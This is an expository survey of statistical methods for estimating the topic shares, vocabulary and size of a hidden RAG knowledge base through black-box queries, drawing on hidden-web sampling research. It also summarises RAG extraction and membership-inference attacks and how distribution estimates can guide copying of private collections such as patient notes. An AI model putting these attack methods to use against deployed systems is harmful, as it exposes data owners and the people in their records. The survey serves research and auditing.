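# Estimating the distribution of a hidden knowledge base through black-box queries to a retrieval system

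## What a retrieval system hides, and what an outsider may want to know

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question by looking up passages in a document collection and writing its answer from them. Companies use RAG to build chatbots that answer questions about manuals, contracts, emails or medical records without training a model on them. The collection, or knowledge base, usually stays private. Users have only black-box access, meaning they can type questions and read answers but can't see the index, the similarity scores or the model's internals.

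Even so, someone who sends enough questions may learn a good deal about the collection as a whole, including its topics and their proportions, its vocabulary and its size. Two groups of researchers have worked on this and seldom cite each other. From about 1998, people studying search engines and web databases worked out how to sample a collection through its search box. Since 2024, security researchers have been attacking RAG systems, mostly to copy their contents, and some have found that they need similar estimates.

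### How the system answers

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant over 1,000 patient notes. Before anyone asks a question, the clinic's software splits the notes into chunks, the pieces it stores and retrieves as single units. These notes are short, so each makes one chunk. An encoder, a separate and much smaller model, turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) uses an encoder in its experiments that produces 384 numbers per text. The software stores the 1,000 vectors alongside the notes.

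A nurse now asks how patients tolerate the diabetes drug metformin in the first month. The same encoder embeds her question, and the software compares the result with all 1,000 stored vectors and takes the k nearest. With k = 3, suppose these are notes 212, 587 and 90, at similarities of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.77. Write $\mathcal{D} = \{d_1, \dots, d_N\}$ for the knowledge base, $E$ for the encoder and $\sigma$ for the similarity measure. A survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, which credits Lewis and colleagues (2020) with the method, gives this top-k retrieval step as

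$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(d_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right),$$

meaning the k chunks with the highest scores for the query $q$. The software pastes the three notes into a template together with the question and an instruction $P$, for example to answer from the provided context. The language model $F$ then writes the answer $y$:

$$y = F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D}), P).$$

The nurse reads that some patients had nausea, which eased when they took the tablets with food.

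The other 997 notes leave no trace in that answer, and a note that scored 0.76 is as invisible as one about a broken wrist. Of the symbols in the two formulas, an outsider knows only $q$ and $y$. The attack paper *SNAPRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the encoder nor the language model and has no information on the size, domain or structure of the knowledge base. Each answer this attacker receives reflects only three notes, selected by the question. Some notes are retrieved for many questions and others for almost none, so the retrieved notes are a biased sample of the collection.

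### What "distribution" can mean

The corpus distribution of a knowledge base (its statistical make-up) covers several quantities, and a method that estimates one well may be useless for another.

The most common target is a topic's share, the fraction of chunks that belong to that topic. If 500 of the clinic's 1,000 notes concern heart disease, 300 diabetes and 200 mental health, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To estimate them, an outsider needs a sample of notes, some idea of how likely each note was to be sampled, and a rule for assigning notes to topics.

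That rule affects the shares more than it seems to. Suppose 120 of the heart notes are about patients who also take a diabetes drug. Sorting the notes by main diagnosis gives the shares above. If any mention of a diabetes drug puts a note under diabetes, the shares become 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, though the notes are the same. The clinic may have its own list of topics, but the outsider rarely has it and must make one up. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a clustering algorithm to group the keywords found in answers and treats each cluster as a topic, so its topics depend on the algorithm and on what the system has returned so far.

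The distribution also depends on the unit being counted. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) build some test systems from whole records, others from chunks cut from longer documents, and others from triplets that link two entities by a relation. If each of the clinic's heart notes made three chunks and every other note made one, heart disease would account for 1,500 of the 2,000 chunks, or 75 percent, but still half of the notes.

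To say how far an estimate of shares is from the truth, a common measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \hat{p}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - \hat{p}_j|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose an outsider has collected 40 of the clinic's notes, of which 26 concern heart disease, 10 diabetes and 4 mental health. The estimated shares are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and the distance from the true shares by main diagnosis is

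$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.5-0.65| + |0.3-0.25| + |0.2-0.10|\right) = 0.15.$$

For the estimate to be correct, 150 of the 1,000 notes would have to change topic. This error is meaningful only if the estimate and the true shares use the same topics. The same estimate is off by 0.27 against the shares found by sorting the notes by drug.

An outsider may also want word statistics. A word's document frequency is the number of chunks that contain it, and its term frequency counts every occurrence, so "insulin" might have a document frequency of 250 and a term frequency of 900. Estimates for common words stabilize quickly as the sample grows, but a word that occurs in just two of the 1,000 notes will be missing from a random sample of 50 about nine times in ten. An estimate of the vocabulary therefore has to allow for words that the sample doesn't contain, whereas a sample will rarely miss any of three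 large topics.

An outsider may also want to know how densely the notes are packed in each region of the embedding space, without reference to topics or words. That density depends on the encoder, and the outsider doesn't have the clinic's. The attacker in *SNAPRAG* uses a local encoder that differs from the target's. Notes that are close together under one encoder may be further apart under the other, and the outsider can measure only the arrangement that their own encoder produces.

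Then there is the share of records with some attribute, such as the fraction of patients who are HIV-positive. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, define it for the datasets used to fine-tune models, and the definition carries over directly. If $a(d_i)$ is 1 when record $d_i$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise, the share is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(d_i).$$

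The difficulty is filling in $a$. In one of the attacks, the attacker labels each sampled text as having the property, lacking it or being unclear, then drops the unclear texts and computes the ratio from the rest. If 100 sampled notes include 6 that record a positive HIV test, 54 that record a negative one and 40 that record no test, the positive share is 10 percent when the 40 are dropped and 6 percent when they are counted as negative. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on why those patients have no test on file.

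The last quantity is total size, which proportions cannot reveal. The outsider's 40 notes could have come from 1,000 or from 100,000. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Randomized Generalization for Aggregate Suppression Over Hidden Web Databases*, describe a simple estimator for a database behind a search form, such as a used-car site on which every search must name a ZIP code. The outsider picks one of the about 42,000 ZIP codes at random, counts the cars it returns and multiplies by 42,000, so two cars give an estimate of 84,000. A single estimate is very noisy but right on average, and averaging repeated estimates reduces the noise.

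The estimator works because each car appears under exactly one ZIP code and the site returns all the matches. A standard RAG system meets neither condition. The same note can answer hundreds of questions, and the system always returns k results, whether the collection holds a thousand notes or a million, so counting results doesn't help estimate its size. That estimate requires other information, such as how often the same note turns up twice.

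### How much the outsider sees

Whether an outsider can notice that a document has turned up twice depends on what the system shows. The most informative interface is a ranked list of documents with titles or addresses. With this list, the outsider can see exactly which documents a query returned and in what order, and can easily count repeats.

At the next level of access down, the system writes an answer and quotes or cites some of the passages behind it. The outsider can still match quotations against each other, but may mistake two fragments of one note for two notes, and can't see passages that the model retrieved but didn't quote. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how much narrower this view is on the public web by sending 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search engines. The first results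 page of the two traditional engines held 10.3 distinct addresses on average, while the AI answers cited 4.3. Gemini cited no website in 38 percent of its responses and Grok cited none in 82 percent, which would have left an outsider no sources to count in those answers. The products will have changed since 2025.

The least revealing systems return only free text. *Connect the Dots* (2026), another attack paper, assumes a service that shows only the final answer, without retrieval scores or document identifiers. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) describes this setup as common among companies that offer advice from an internal datastore. The clinic's assistant also works this way. Its sentence about nausea might be based on three notes, one, or none, since the model could have written it from general medical knowledge.

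Some interfaces return slightly more than text. Anderson and colleagues also test a "gray-box" attacker, who sees the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. The outsider's prior knowledge also matters. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) treats it separately from access, since an attacker limited to queries may still hold part of the collection, or text from a similar one. Knowing only the subject area helps less. In *Connect the Dots*, an attacker who doesn't know the subject area sends one harmless question and condenses the reply into a short topic phrase.

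### Aggregates, membership and copies

Estimating a distribution is easy to confuse with two other things that an outsider might do to the clinic.

Membership inference tests whether a particular document is in the collection. The attacker normally has that document already, as *E-MIA* (2026) states. Anderson and colleagues paste the text into a query and ask the model for a yes or no answer on whether it appears in the context. Someone who holds a patient's letter can learn this way that the patient attended the clinic, which may be a serious breach, but learns nothing about how many heart patients there are. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports that such a test takes about five queries per document. To estimate topic shares from these tests, an attacker would already need a fair sample of the collection.

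The goal of copying is to recover the text itself. Qi and colleagues score an untargeted attack by how much of the knowledge base its answers cover, and *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) adds fidelity, meaning whether the recovered text preserves the original content accurately. Fidelity hardly matters for estimating topic shares, since a garbled paraphrase of a heart note still counts as a heart note. Estimating shares also requires far fewer notes. With three notes per answer, copying the clinic's whole collection takes at least 334 queries, even if no note is returned twice. A random sample of 100 notes would place the share of heart disease within about 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and would be nearly as accurate if the clinic had a million notes.

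Retrieval does not return random samples, though, so even a large set of copied notes can give the wrong shares. Huang and colleagues similarly report that text extracted from a model's training data is typically a biased sample of the whole.

The security literature on RAG has mostly studied membership and copying. Tran and colleagues sort targeted privacy attacks into membership inference, extraction and "confused deputy" cases, in which a user gets a system with wider permissions to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see. In their classification, untargeted attacks try to extract as much of the corpus as possible. None of these classes covers estimating an aggregate property of the corpus.

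### Who wants the estimates

An attacker who wants to copy the knowledge base can use an estimate of its distribution to guide the copying. Lyu and colleagues reason that queries spread over topics in the same proportions as the knowledge base should retrieve more of it, and that comparing what the attacker has retrieved so far with the estimated whole shows what is still missing.

Auditors may want to know what a system draws on without relying on its operator's word. Zhang and colleagues did such an audit of AI search engines and reported that 37 percent of the domains they found appeared only in the AI engines' results. Services that route requests among many collections need to know which one to query. Older systems described each collection, selected a few for each query and merged the results, as Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues recall in *Agent-centric Information Access* (2025).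 They expect the describing step to get harder when the sources are specialized language models without standard descriptions, because a router would then have to judge expertise from the responses. In *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a central server does a cooperative version of this task, directing queries to clients whose private collections generally differ in distribution. AI agents that decide for themselves when to search have the same problem. As *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) puts it, "the agent does not know what is in the knowledge base".

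That paper's remedy is for the knowledge base to include a description of its own documents. If the owner is willing, this surely takes less work than estimating the distribution from outside. Outside estimates become useful when the owner publishes nothing or has a motive to exaggerate, and Kanoulas and colleagues worry about providers who manipulate the system to look more authoritative than they are.

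Owners of web databases first worried about competitors. In *Privacy Preservation of Aggregates in Hidden Databases*, Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2009) give the example of a car dealer with a searchable website. The dealer's listings are all public, and the dealer wants buyers to find them. But a rival could run many searches, work out that a popular model has been in short supply for weeks, and then stock that model or adjust its prices. The dealer therefore wants to hide the count, which no individual record contains. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that medical privacy is usually the reverse, since a hospital may publish how many HIV patients it has but not who they are. A private clinic may well want to protect both. Huang and colleagues list the fraction of patients with HIV among the figures that many medical practices would regard as non-public. Removing every name from the answers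 of the clinic's assistant would not make that fraction harder to estimate.

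## Sampling a collection with queries and estimating its size

In the late 1990s, the STARTS protocol let owners of text databases publish word counts so that search services could choose which databases to query. Some owners had no reason to take part or to be truthful, and even honest counts were hard to compare. In *Query-Based Sampling of Text Databases*, Callan and Connell (2001) ask which database is best for the query "Apple" if one has 2,000 occurrences of "appl", another has 500 of "apple" and a third has 50 of "Apple". The answer depends on how each owner shortened words and treated capital letters before counting. Callan and Connell instead counted words themselves, in documents they retrieved with ordinary searches.

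### Query-based sampling

Their method needs only a search box that returns documents:

1. Choose a word, almost any word, and search for it.
2. Keep the top four documents, and drop any that an earlier search returned.
3. Add the words in the new documents, with their counts, to a running description of the database.
4. Choose a new word at random from the description, skipping numbers and words of fewer than three letters, and search for that.
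5. Stop after a fixed number of documents, usually 300 to 500.

Suppose the clinic's 1,000 notes sat behind such a search box. A search for "nausea" might return four notes on metformin, one of which mentions a sprained ankle. A search for "ankle" might then return notes on sports injuries rather than diabetes. Callan and Connell chose the name "query-based sampling" to stress that each small sample is biased. They hypothesized that many biased samples pooled together would be close enough to a random sample.

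To test it, they sampled three collections whose full contents they knew and compared the sampled descriptions with the real ones. One of their measures, the ctf ratio (for "collection term frequency"), is the share of all word occurrences in the database that the sampled vocabulary accounts for:

$$\text{ctf ratio} = \frac{\sum_{w \in V'} c(w)}{\sum_{w \in V} c(w)},$$

where $c(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the database, $V$ is the full vocabulary and $V'$ the part that the sample has found. If a tiny database contains "apple" four times, "cat" three times, "dog" twice and "bear" once, a sample that has found only "apple" and "cat" has half the vocabulary but a ctf ratio of 70 percent. Callan and Connell left out very common words such as "the", which would have inflated the figure.

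The other measure checks whether the sample puts words in the right order, from the most to the least common. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For $n$ words without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between a word's rank in the sample and its rank in the database. Callan and Connell used a longer version that allows for ties, since a great many words occur in exactly one or two documents.

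| Collection | Documents | Sampled to reach a ctf ratio of 80% | Rank correlation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACM (computer science abstracts) | 3,204 | 232 | 0.80 |
| WSJ88 (a year of the *Wall Street Journal*) | 39,904 | 126 | 0.75 |
| TREC-123 (news, abstracts, government documents) | 1,078,166 | 239 | 0.68 |

These are averages over ten runs, with four documents kept per search. The largest collection has over 300 times as many documents as the smallest, yet needed about the same number of samples. Sampling more than 500 documents hardly improved the rank correlation on TREC-123. This could be a sign of bias, which a larger sample doesn't remove, but a high correlation also becomes harder to reach as rare words enter the comparison.

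Keeping one document per search instead of ten reduced the number of documents needed on TREC-123 from 246 to 183, presumably because documents retrieved by the same word resemble each other, but it made little difference on the other collections. Taking search words from an outside vocabulary instead of the sample gave a more accurate description of WSJ88, but collecting 300 documents took 378 searches instead of 84 because many of the outside words matched nothing new.

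Callan and Connell compared each sample with the other two databases to check whether any few hundred documents in American English would have done as well. A sample of TREC-123 contained most of the frequent words in the other two, but the word rankings rarely agreed across databases, so the samples had picked up something specific to each one. The samples also worked about as well for search as complete descriptions. With TREC-123 split into 100 databases and 300 documents sampled from each, the final search results were 4.8 percent more accurate than with complete descriptions on one set of queries and 3.2 percent less accurate on another.

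Another trial by Callan and Connell suggests that choosing a database requires a less representative sample than estimating topic shares. They sampled 300 documents from a live US government health database covering 18 topics, from arthritis to oral health. The word "hiv" appeared in 254 of them. This was enough to show that a search service should send health questions there, which was all they needed. But AIDS education was only one of the 18 topics. Either records on AIDS made up most of the database, or the sampling over-represented them because it kept drawing query words from the AIDS records it had already retrieved. Callan and Connell could not tell which without the full index.

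The choice of measure can even change which sampling method looks best. Baillie, Azzopardi and Crestani (2006), in *Towards Better Measures*, sampled a collection of web pages and found that the two measures tended to disagree: descriptions with a higher ctf ratio usually had a lower rank correlation. They proposed the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which compares the actual word frequencies:

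$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{\hat p(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the word's share of all word occurrences in the database and $\hat p(w)$ is its share in the sample, with a small constant added so that no word has a share of zero. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Callan and Connell had expected frequent words to make the best queries, since they appear in all sorts of documents, and were surprised when words chosen at random did better. Under the new measure, frequent words did better than random ones.

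### When to stop

A fixed limit of 300 or 500 documents is too many for a small collection and may be too few for a large and varied one. Baillie, Azzopardi and Crestani, in *Adaptive Query-Based Sampling of Distributed Collections*, let the sampling stop itself. Their rule needs a set $Q$ of questions that users are likely to ask, for example from old query logs. After each round $k$, it computes how probable those questions are under the word frequencies $\hat\theta_k$ of the sample so far,

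$$\ell(\hat\theta_k, Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{w \in q} \log p(w \mid \hat\theta_k),$$

and sampling ends once a round improves this figure by less than a small threshold, 0.01 in their experiments.

They tried the rule on about a million news articles, split by topic into 88 collections of very unequal size. The rule ended sampling after an average of 456 documents per collection. When a search service used those samples to pick the most promising 5 percent of collections, it scored 0.66 on a measure of how many of the relevant documents those collections held. It scored 0.54 with fixed samples of 500 documents and 0.58 with fixed samples of 1,000. On collections of equal size the gain was much smaller, 0.126 against 0.113 for about 500 documents each.

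The stopping point depends on the questions in $Q$. With 50 questions instead of 200, the average sample from the 88 collections fell to 235 documents. Baillie and colleagues accept this because they want a description that serves a service's users, and they doubt that it has to be an unbiased picture of the collection. Estimating topic shares does require an unbiased picture. The rule is also weak for this purpose because the improvement from a round is small both when the sample is complete and when the searches keep covering the same part of the collection.

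### Words that the sample misses

*When one Sample is not Enough* (Ipeirotis and Gravano, 2004) reports that 15,158 of about 12 million entries in PubMed, a medical database, matched "hemophilia". At roughly one entry in 800, even a truly random sample of 300 would miss the word about two times in three. A search service relying on a sample that missed it might never send a question about hemophilia to PubMed.

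The ctf ratio gives common words more weight, so it can be high even when a sample misses most of the distinct words in a collection. Ipeirotis and Gravano sampled 315 websites, taking at most 300 documents from each. The samples covered 87.5 percent of the vocabulary on a similar weighted measure, but 42.4 percent when each word was counted once.

Their remedy, called shrinkage, borrows from similar databases. It places each database in a hierarchy of topics, such as Health, then Diseases, then AIDS, and pools the samples from all the databases under each heading. The revised estimate of the share of documents in database $D$ that contain word $w$ is a weighted average,

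$$\hat p_R(w \mid D) = \lambda_D\, \hat p(w \mid D) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \hat p(w \mid C_i),$$

where the $C_i$ are the headings above $D$, from the narrowest to the broadest, plus a uniform distribution that gives every word the same small value. The weights add up to 1, and an iterative procedure called expectation maximization sets them. For the website AIDS.org, its own sample received a weight of 0.421 and the AIDS heading 0.414. A word missing from the site's sample, but present in 10 percent of documents under the AIDS heading, would therefore get an estimate of at least 4 percent.

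For the 315 websites, shrinkage raised the weighted coverage from 87.5 to 96.2 percent, but it raised the share of distinct words covered only from 42.4 to 43.8 percent. Adding a correction to the estimated frequencies brought that share to 48.9 percent. About one in twenty words in the new summaries did not occur in the database. This trade-off suits a search service, which loses little by sending an occasional query to the wrong place. Shrinkage is less useful to an outsider studying the clinic. It would fill the gaps in the sample with what other clinics' notes contain, so anything unusual about this clinic's rare cases would tend to disappear from the estimate.

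### Estimating size from repeats

Callan and Connell left open whether query-based sampling could reveal the number of documents in a database. The usual approach comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake. With $n_1$ documents in the first sample, $n_2$ in the second and $m$ in both, the capture-recapture estimate is

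$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two samples of 300 documents share 30, the estimated collection size is $300 \times 300 / 30 = 3{,}000$. The samples have to be large enough to overlap. Lu and Li, in *Estimating Deep Web Data Source Size by Capture-Recapture Method*, put the minimum sample size at roughly the square root of the collection size. At that minimum, two random samples of 1,000 from a million documents would share one on average.

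Single searches rarely return that many documents, so Lu and Li derive a version for a long series of small samples. Divide the total number of documents returned, counting repeats, by the number of distinct ones, and call the result $OR$, the overlapping rate. If every document is equally likely to turn up, the fraction $P$ of the collection seen so far satisfies

$$OR = -\frac{\ln(1-P)}{P}, \qquad \text{or approximately} \qquad P \approx 1 - OR^{-2.1},$$

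where the approximation is good as long as $P$ is below one half. The size estimate is the number of distinct documents divided by $P$. Suppose an outsider asks the clinic's assistant 100 questions, can see the three notes behind each answer, and finds 260 distinct notes among the 300. Then $OR$ is 1.154, $P$ is 0.26 and the estimate is about 1,000, which is correct.

If some notes are more likely to be retrieved than others, repeats appear sooner than they would under equal chances, and the size estimate is too low. In keyword search, long documents are more likely to be retrieved because they contain more words. With 220 distinct notes among the 300, the same formula gives about 460.

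The error can be large even when both samples look respectable. Take a collection of 3,000 documents in which 1,000 are easy to find, each with a probability of 0.24 of landing in any one sample, while the other 2,000 have a probability of only 0.03. An average sample then holds 240 easy documents and 60 hard ones, 300 in all, as before. But the expected overlap is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.24^2 + 2{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = 57.6 + 1.8 = 59.4,$$

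and the estimate becomes $300 \times 300 / 59.4 \approx 1{,}515$, about half the true size. Nearly all the shared documents come from the easy third. Averaging over more pairs of samples makes the estimate steadier but leaves it centered near 1,515.

A little algebra shows what has to go wrong. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that document $i$ lands in the first and the second sample, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. For reasonably large samples, the estimate settles near

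$$\hat N \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i \sum_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i q_i} = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{cov}(p,q)}{\bar p\,\bar q}}.$$

Unequal probabilities don't distort the estimate if they are uncorrelated between the two samples. In the example, the estimate is too low because the same 1,000 documents are easy to retrieve both times, which makes the denominator 1.98. The estimate will be far too high if the outsider draws one sample from the clinic with questions about heart disease and the other with questions about mental health, because few notes will appear in both.

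Lu and Li correct for documents' unequal chances of being returned by adding a term for how unequal those chances are. In simulations, the correction works very well when the degree of inequality is known. They note that on search engines that show only the top k results, the method works only if queries rarely match more than k documents. A retrieval system that always returns the nearest k chunks doesn't meet this condition, because it cuts off its list on every query.

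### Match counts and query pools

Sample-resample, a method that Lu and Li credit to Si and colleagues, uses match counts instead of repeats. Suppose "insulin" occurs in 75 of 300 sampled documents, or 25 percent, and a search for it reports 750 matches. If the sample is representative, those 750 are 25 percent of the collection, so the collection holds 3,000 documents. The method needs a search engine that reports an accurate number of matches. Many engines report no number or a wrong one, according to *Resource Selection for Federated Search on the Web* (Nguyen, Demeester and colleagues, 2016). A RAG system doesn't report the number of matches.

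Broder and colleagues (2006) used a more careful method based on a pool of queries, such as all eight-digit numbers. Sending every query in the pool is impractical, so the outsider sends a random selection and downloads all the documents that match. A document containing five numbers from the pool could turn up under five different queries, so each appearance counts as one fifth of a document. Multiplying the average total per query by the size of the pool gives an estimate of how many documents match at least one query in the pool.

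That still leaves out documents that contain no eight-digit number. One version of the method checks what fraction of a uniform random sample of documents the pool covers, but the outsider has no such sample. The more practical version uses a second pool, as unrelated to the first as possible, and treats the documents covered by each pool as the two catches in capture-recapture. If one pool covers 900 documents, the other covers 1,000, and 300 match both, the estimate is again 3,000. Choosing unrelated pools is meant to bring the covariance in the formula above close to zero.

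Lu and Li object that downloading and analyzing so many documents is slow, and impossible on sites that show only basic information about each item. Nguyen and colleagues tried a less demanding variant on 108 real search engines. They sent 197 queries to each engine, collected up to ten results per query, split the queries at random into two sets and applied capture-recapture to the results. This gave an estimate of 923,000 pages for Google, while another method, which compared the number of results for each query with how often its words occur in a large crawl of the web, gave 562 million.

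Nobody outside Google could say what the true figure was, but the lower estimate, 923,000, reflects how many pages Nguyen and colleagues had collected. Half of the queries return at most about 985 pages, and the product of two such samples is about 970,000. If the samples had shared two pages, the estimate could not have exceeded 485,000. The two sets of Google results therefore almost certainly had one page in common or none, and Nguyen and colleagues set the overlap to one when there was none. Any much larger engine would have received a similar estimate. The crawl-based method is not a safe alternative for RAG either. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it gives a very high estimate for any engine that always returns the maximum number of results, whether or not they match the query.

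### How much is still unseen

An outsider may settle for knowing whether further queries would turn up anything new. The Good-Turing estimate answers this from the documents seen exactly once. If $f_1$ is their number and $n$ is the number of draws so far, counting repeats, the chance that the next draw is new is approximately

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If we set aside one of the $n$ draws at random, the other draws will not include that document if it was seen exactly once. This is true for a fraction $f_1/n$ of the draws.

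In the clinic example with 300 draws and 260 distinct notes, suppose 223 notes came up once, 34 twice and 3 three times. The estimate is $223/300 = 0.74$, and 740 of the 1,000 notes are in fact still unseen. The same counts can predict the yield of a longer run. If $f_s$ is the number of documents seen exactly $s$ times, then sending $t$ times as many queries again should turn up

$$\hat U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

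new documents. Another 100 questions to the clinic ($t = 1$) should add $223 - 34 + 3 = 192$ notes. For $t$ above 1 the powers grow quickly and the sum swings wildly, so statisticians damp the later terms. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses such a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but has not yet mentioned.

These predictions depend on the querying method as much as on the collection. The 0.74 equals the share of unseen notes only because every note was equally likely to turn up. If 80 percent of draws in the earlier example of 3,000 documents landed among the easy 1,000, the Good-Turing estimate after 3,000 draws would be about 22 percent, which is the correct chance that the next draw is new. But 52 percent of the documents would still be unseen, most of them hard ones that the next draw is unlikely to hit.

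If the queries could never reach the other 2,000 documents, the estimate after 3,000 draws would drop to about 5 percent, even though 68 percent of the collection would be unseen. Counting repeats cannot reveal these documents, because they have no effect on the data. Capture-recapture would also miss them and would estimate the collection at 1,000 documents.

### What is known about embedding-based retrieval

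Callan and Connell and later researchers worked with search engines that match words. Nobody seems to have published a test of these size estimators on a collection of text embeddings. Evidence suggests that embedding-based systems return some documents far more readily than others, which is discouraging for using the estimators on them.

A document's *retrievability* is how easy it is to find. The simplest measure, used in *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), is the number of queries in a given set that return the document among the top results. Some documents are systematically harder to find in keyword search too, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) traces the study of this bias back to before neural retrieval. Embeddings add a geometric cause, because a text whose vector lies near the center of the collection is fairly close to every query and becomes a "hub" that keeps being retrieved whatever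 the question.

*HypRAG* (2026) measured this effect by running 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and recording the top ten results for each. Those queries returned 69,800 results in total, so at least 30 percent of the passages had to go unseen. With the worst encoder design tested, 97.45 percent went unseen, and about 2,550 passages filled all the results, appearing an average of 27 times each. An outsider would calculate a Good-Turing estimate of at most 3.7 percent, since no more than 2,550 of the 69,800 results could be passages seen only once. Capture-recapture would probably give an estimate of a few thousand passages for the whole collection. Other designs tested spread the results much more evenly, so the bias can be far milder. But an outsider doesn't know which encoder the system uses, and *From Topology to Retrieval* reports that retrievability changes with the encoder even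 when the queries stay the same.

Attacks on RAG systems show that a method can start finding far fewer new items long before it has retrieved the whole collection. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes six runs of 2,500 queries against systems that retrieve images as well as text. The first 500 queries of each run found between 273 and 356 new items and the last 500 found only between 50 and 131, though no run had exhausted its collection. Such a slowdown could mean that the collection is running out or that the queries keep returning to the same region.

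*Connect the Dots* compares several attacks on the same collections, which makes it possible to tell a stalled attack from a nearly exhausted collection. Within 5,000 queries, an earlier attack, RAGThief, reached less than half of the documents in most of the collections and often stalled. The paper's own method, which plans its queries with a graph of the entities it has found, reached more than 90 percent in three of them. A RAGThief user who judged by the number of new documents per query would have wrongly concluded that few documents were left.

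Trying several kinds of retrieval helps, but may not be enough. *Re:CAP* (2026) is a tool for auditing what a retrieval system overlooks. On TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research papers, 21.2 percent of the relevant documents it found were missing from the top 500 results of keyword search, embedding search and a mixture of both. Different questions might well have found those documents, but a chatbot typically uses only a handful of results rather than 500.

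The closest thing to a size estimator for nearest-neighbor search comes from work on map services such as Google Maps, which return the places nearest to a given point, much as a RAG system returns the chunks nearest to a query. *Aggregate Estimations over Location Based Services* (2015) shows how to estimate the number of places without bias through such an interface. For each result, it works out the area of the map from which a search would return that place, and it gives less weight to places with larger areas. One of its tests estimated the number of Starbucks branches in the United States, which could be compared with the company's own figure. In a RAG system, the corresponding region lies in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions and is much harder to measure than a polygon on a map. An outsider can search a map from any point, but can probe an embedding space only by writing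 texts and guessing where an unknown encoder will place them.

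## Correcting the sample for documents that are returned too often

Callan and Connell hoped that many small, biased samples would add up to a representative one. An outsider who knows how much more readily a system returns some documents than others can correct the bias exactly, by giving less weight to the documents it returns more readily.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

A document's inclusion probability is the chance that the system returns it under a given way of choosing queries. Suppose a clinic has 800 notes on topic A and 200 on topic B, and each question returns one note. A random question is four times as likely to return any given B note as any given A note. The inclusion probabilities are then 1/1,600 for each A note and 1/400 for each B note, so each topic accounts for half of the answers. An outsider who asks 100 questions will see about 50 notes on each topic and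 may conclude that the collection is split evenly.

The correction gives each returned note $i$ a weight of $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is its inclusion probability. The estimated share of topic A is

$$\hat s_A = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_A} 1/p_i}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/p_i},$$

where $S$ is the sample, with repeats included, and $S_A$ is the part of it on topic A. The 50 A notes have a total weight of $50 \times 1{,}600 = 80{,}000$ and the 50 B notes a total of $50 \times 400 = 20{,}000$, so the estimated shares are 80 and 20 percent, which is correct.

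This works because a note with probability $p_i$ turns up in a fraction $p_i$ of the draws and counts $1/p_i$ each time. On average it adds exactly 1 per draw, however easy or hard it is to find, and the notes on topic A together add

$$\sum_{i \in A} p_i \cdot \frac{1}{p_i} = N_A,$$

the number of notes on that topic. Dividing the two totals by the 100 draws gives 800 and 200, so exact probabilities reveal the size of the collection as well. The shares require less information. It is enough to know that a B note is four times as likely to appear as an A note.

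If the outsider wrongly believes the ratio is two, the estimate for topic A is 67 percent, which is closer to the truth than 50 percent but still wrong. Notes with an inclusion probability of zero are a worse problem. If 300 of the A notes were never returned for any question, even the best possible weights would give topic A a share of 500/700, or 71 percent.

A simpler method is to ignore the probabilities and count each distinct note once. This stops popular notes from counting many times, but the estimate improves slowly as the outsider asks more questions. After 400 questions, the outsider would expect to have seen 177 different A notes and 126 different B notes, which puts topic A at 58 percent. After 1,600 questions, more than the number of notes in the collection, the figure would still be only 72 percent. ALDEN, the attack that treats clusters of keywords as topics, also uses unweighted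 shares.

### Long documents in keyword search

For web search engines, page length was the main reason some pages were more likely to be sampled than others. *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines* (Bharat and Broder, 1998) aims to compare engines using random pages from their indexes. Bharat and Broder collected words and their frequencies from pages in the Yahoo! directory, combined a few of the words into a random query, and picked a random page from the results.

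Long pages match more of these queries, and online dictionaries and word lists are the extreme case because they match almost any combination of unrelated words. The engines also showed only the top results, typically 1,000, so queries with more matches than that favored highly ranked pages. Bharat and Broder used the word frequencies to pick queries with few matches, which became harder as the web grew and the limit stayed the same. Adding words to a query reduces the number of matches but raises the proportion of dictionaries among them.

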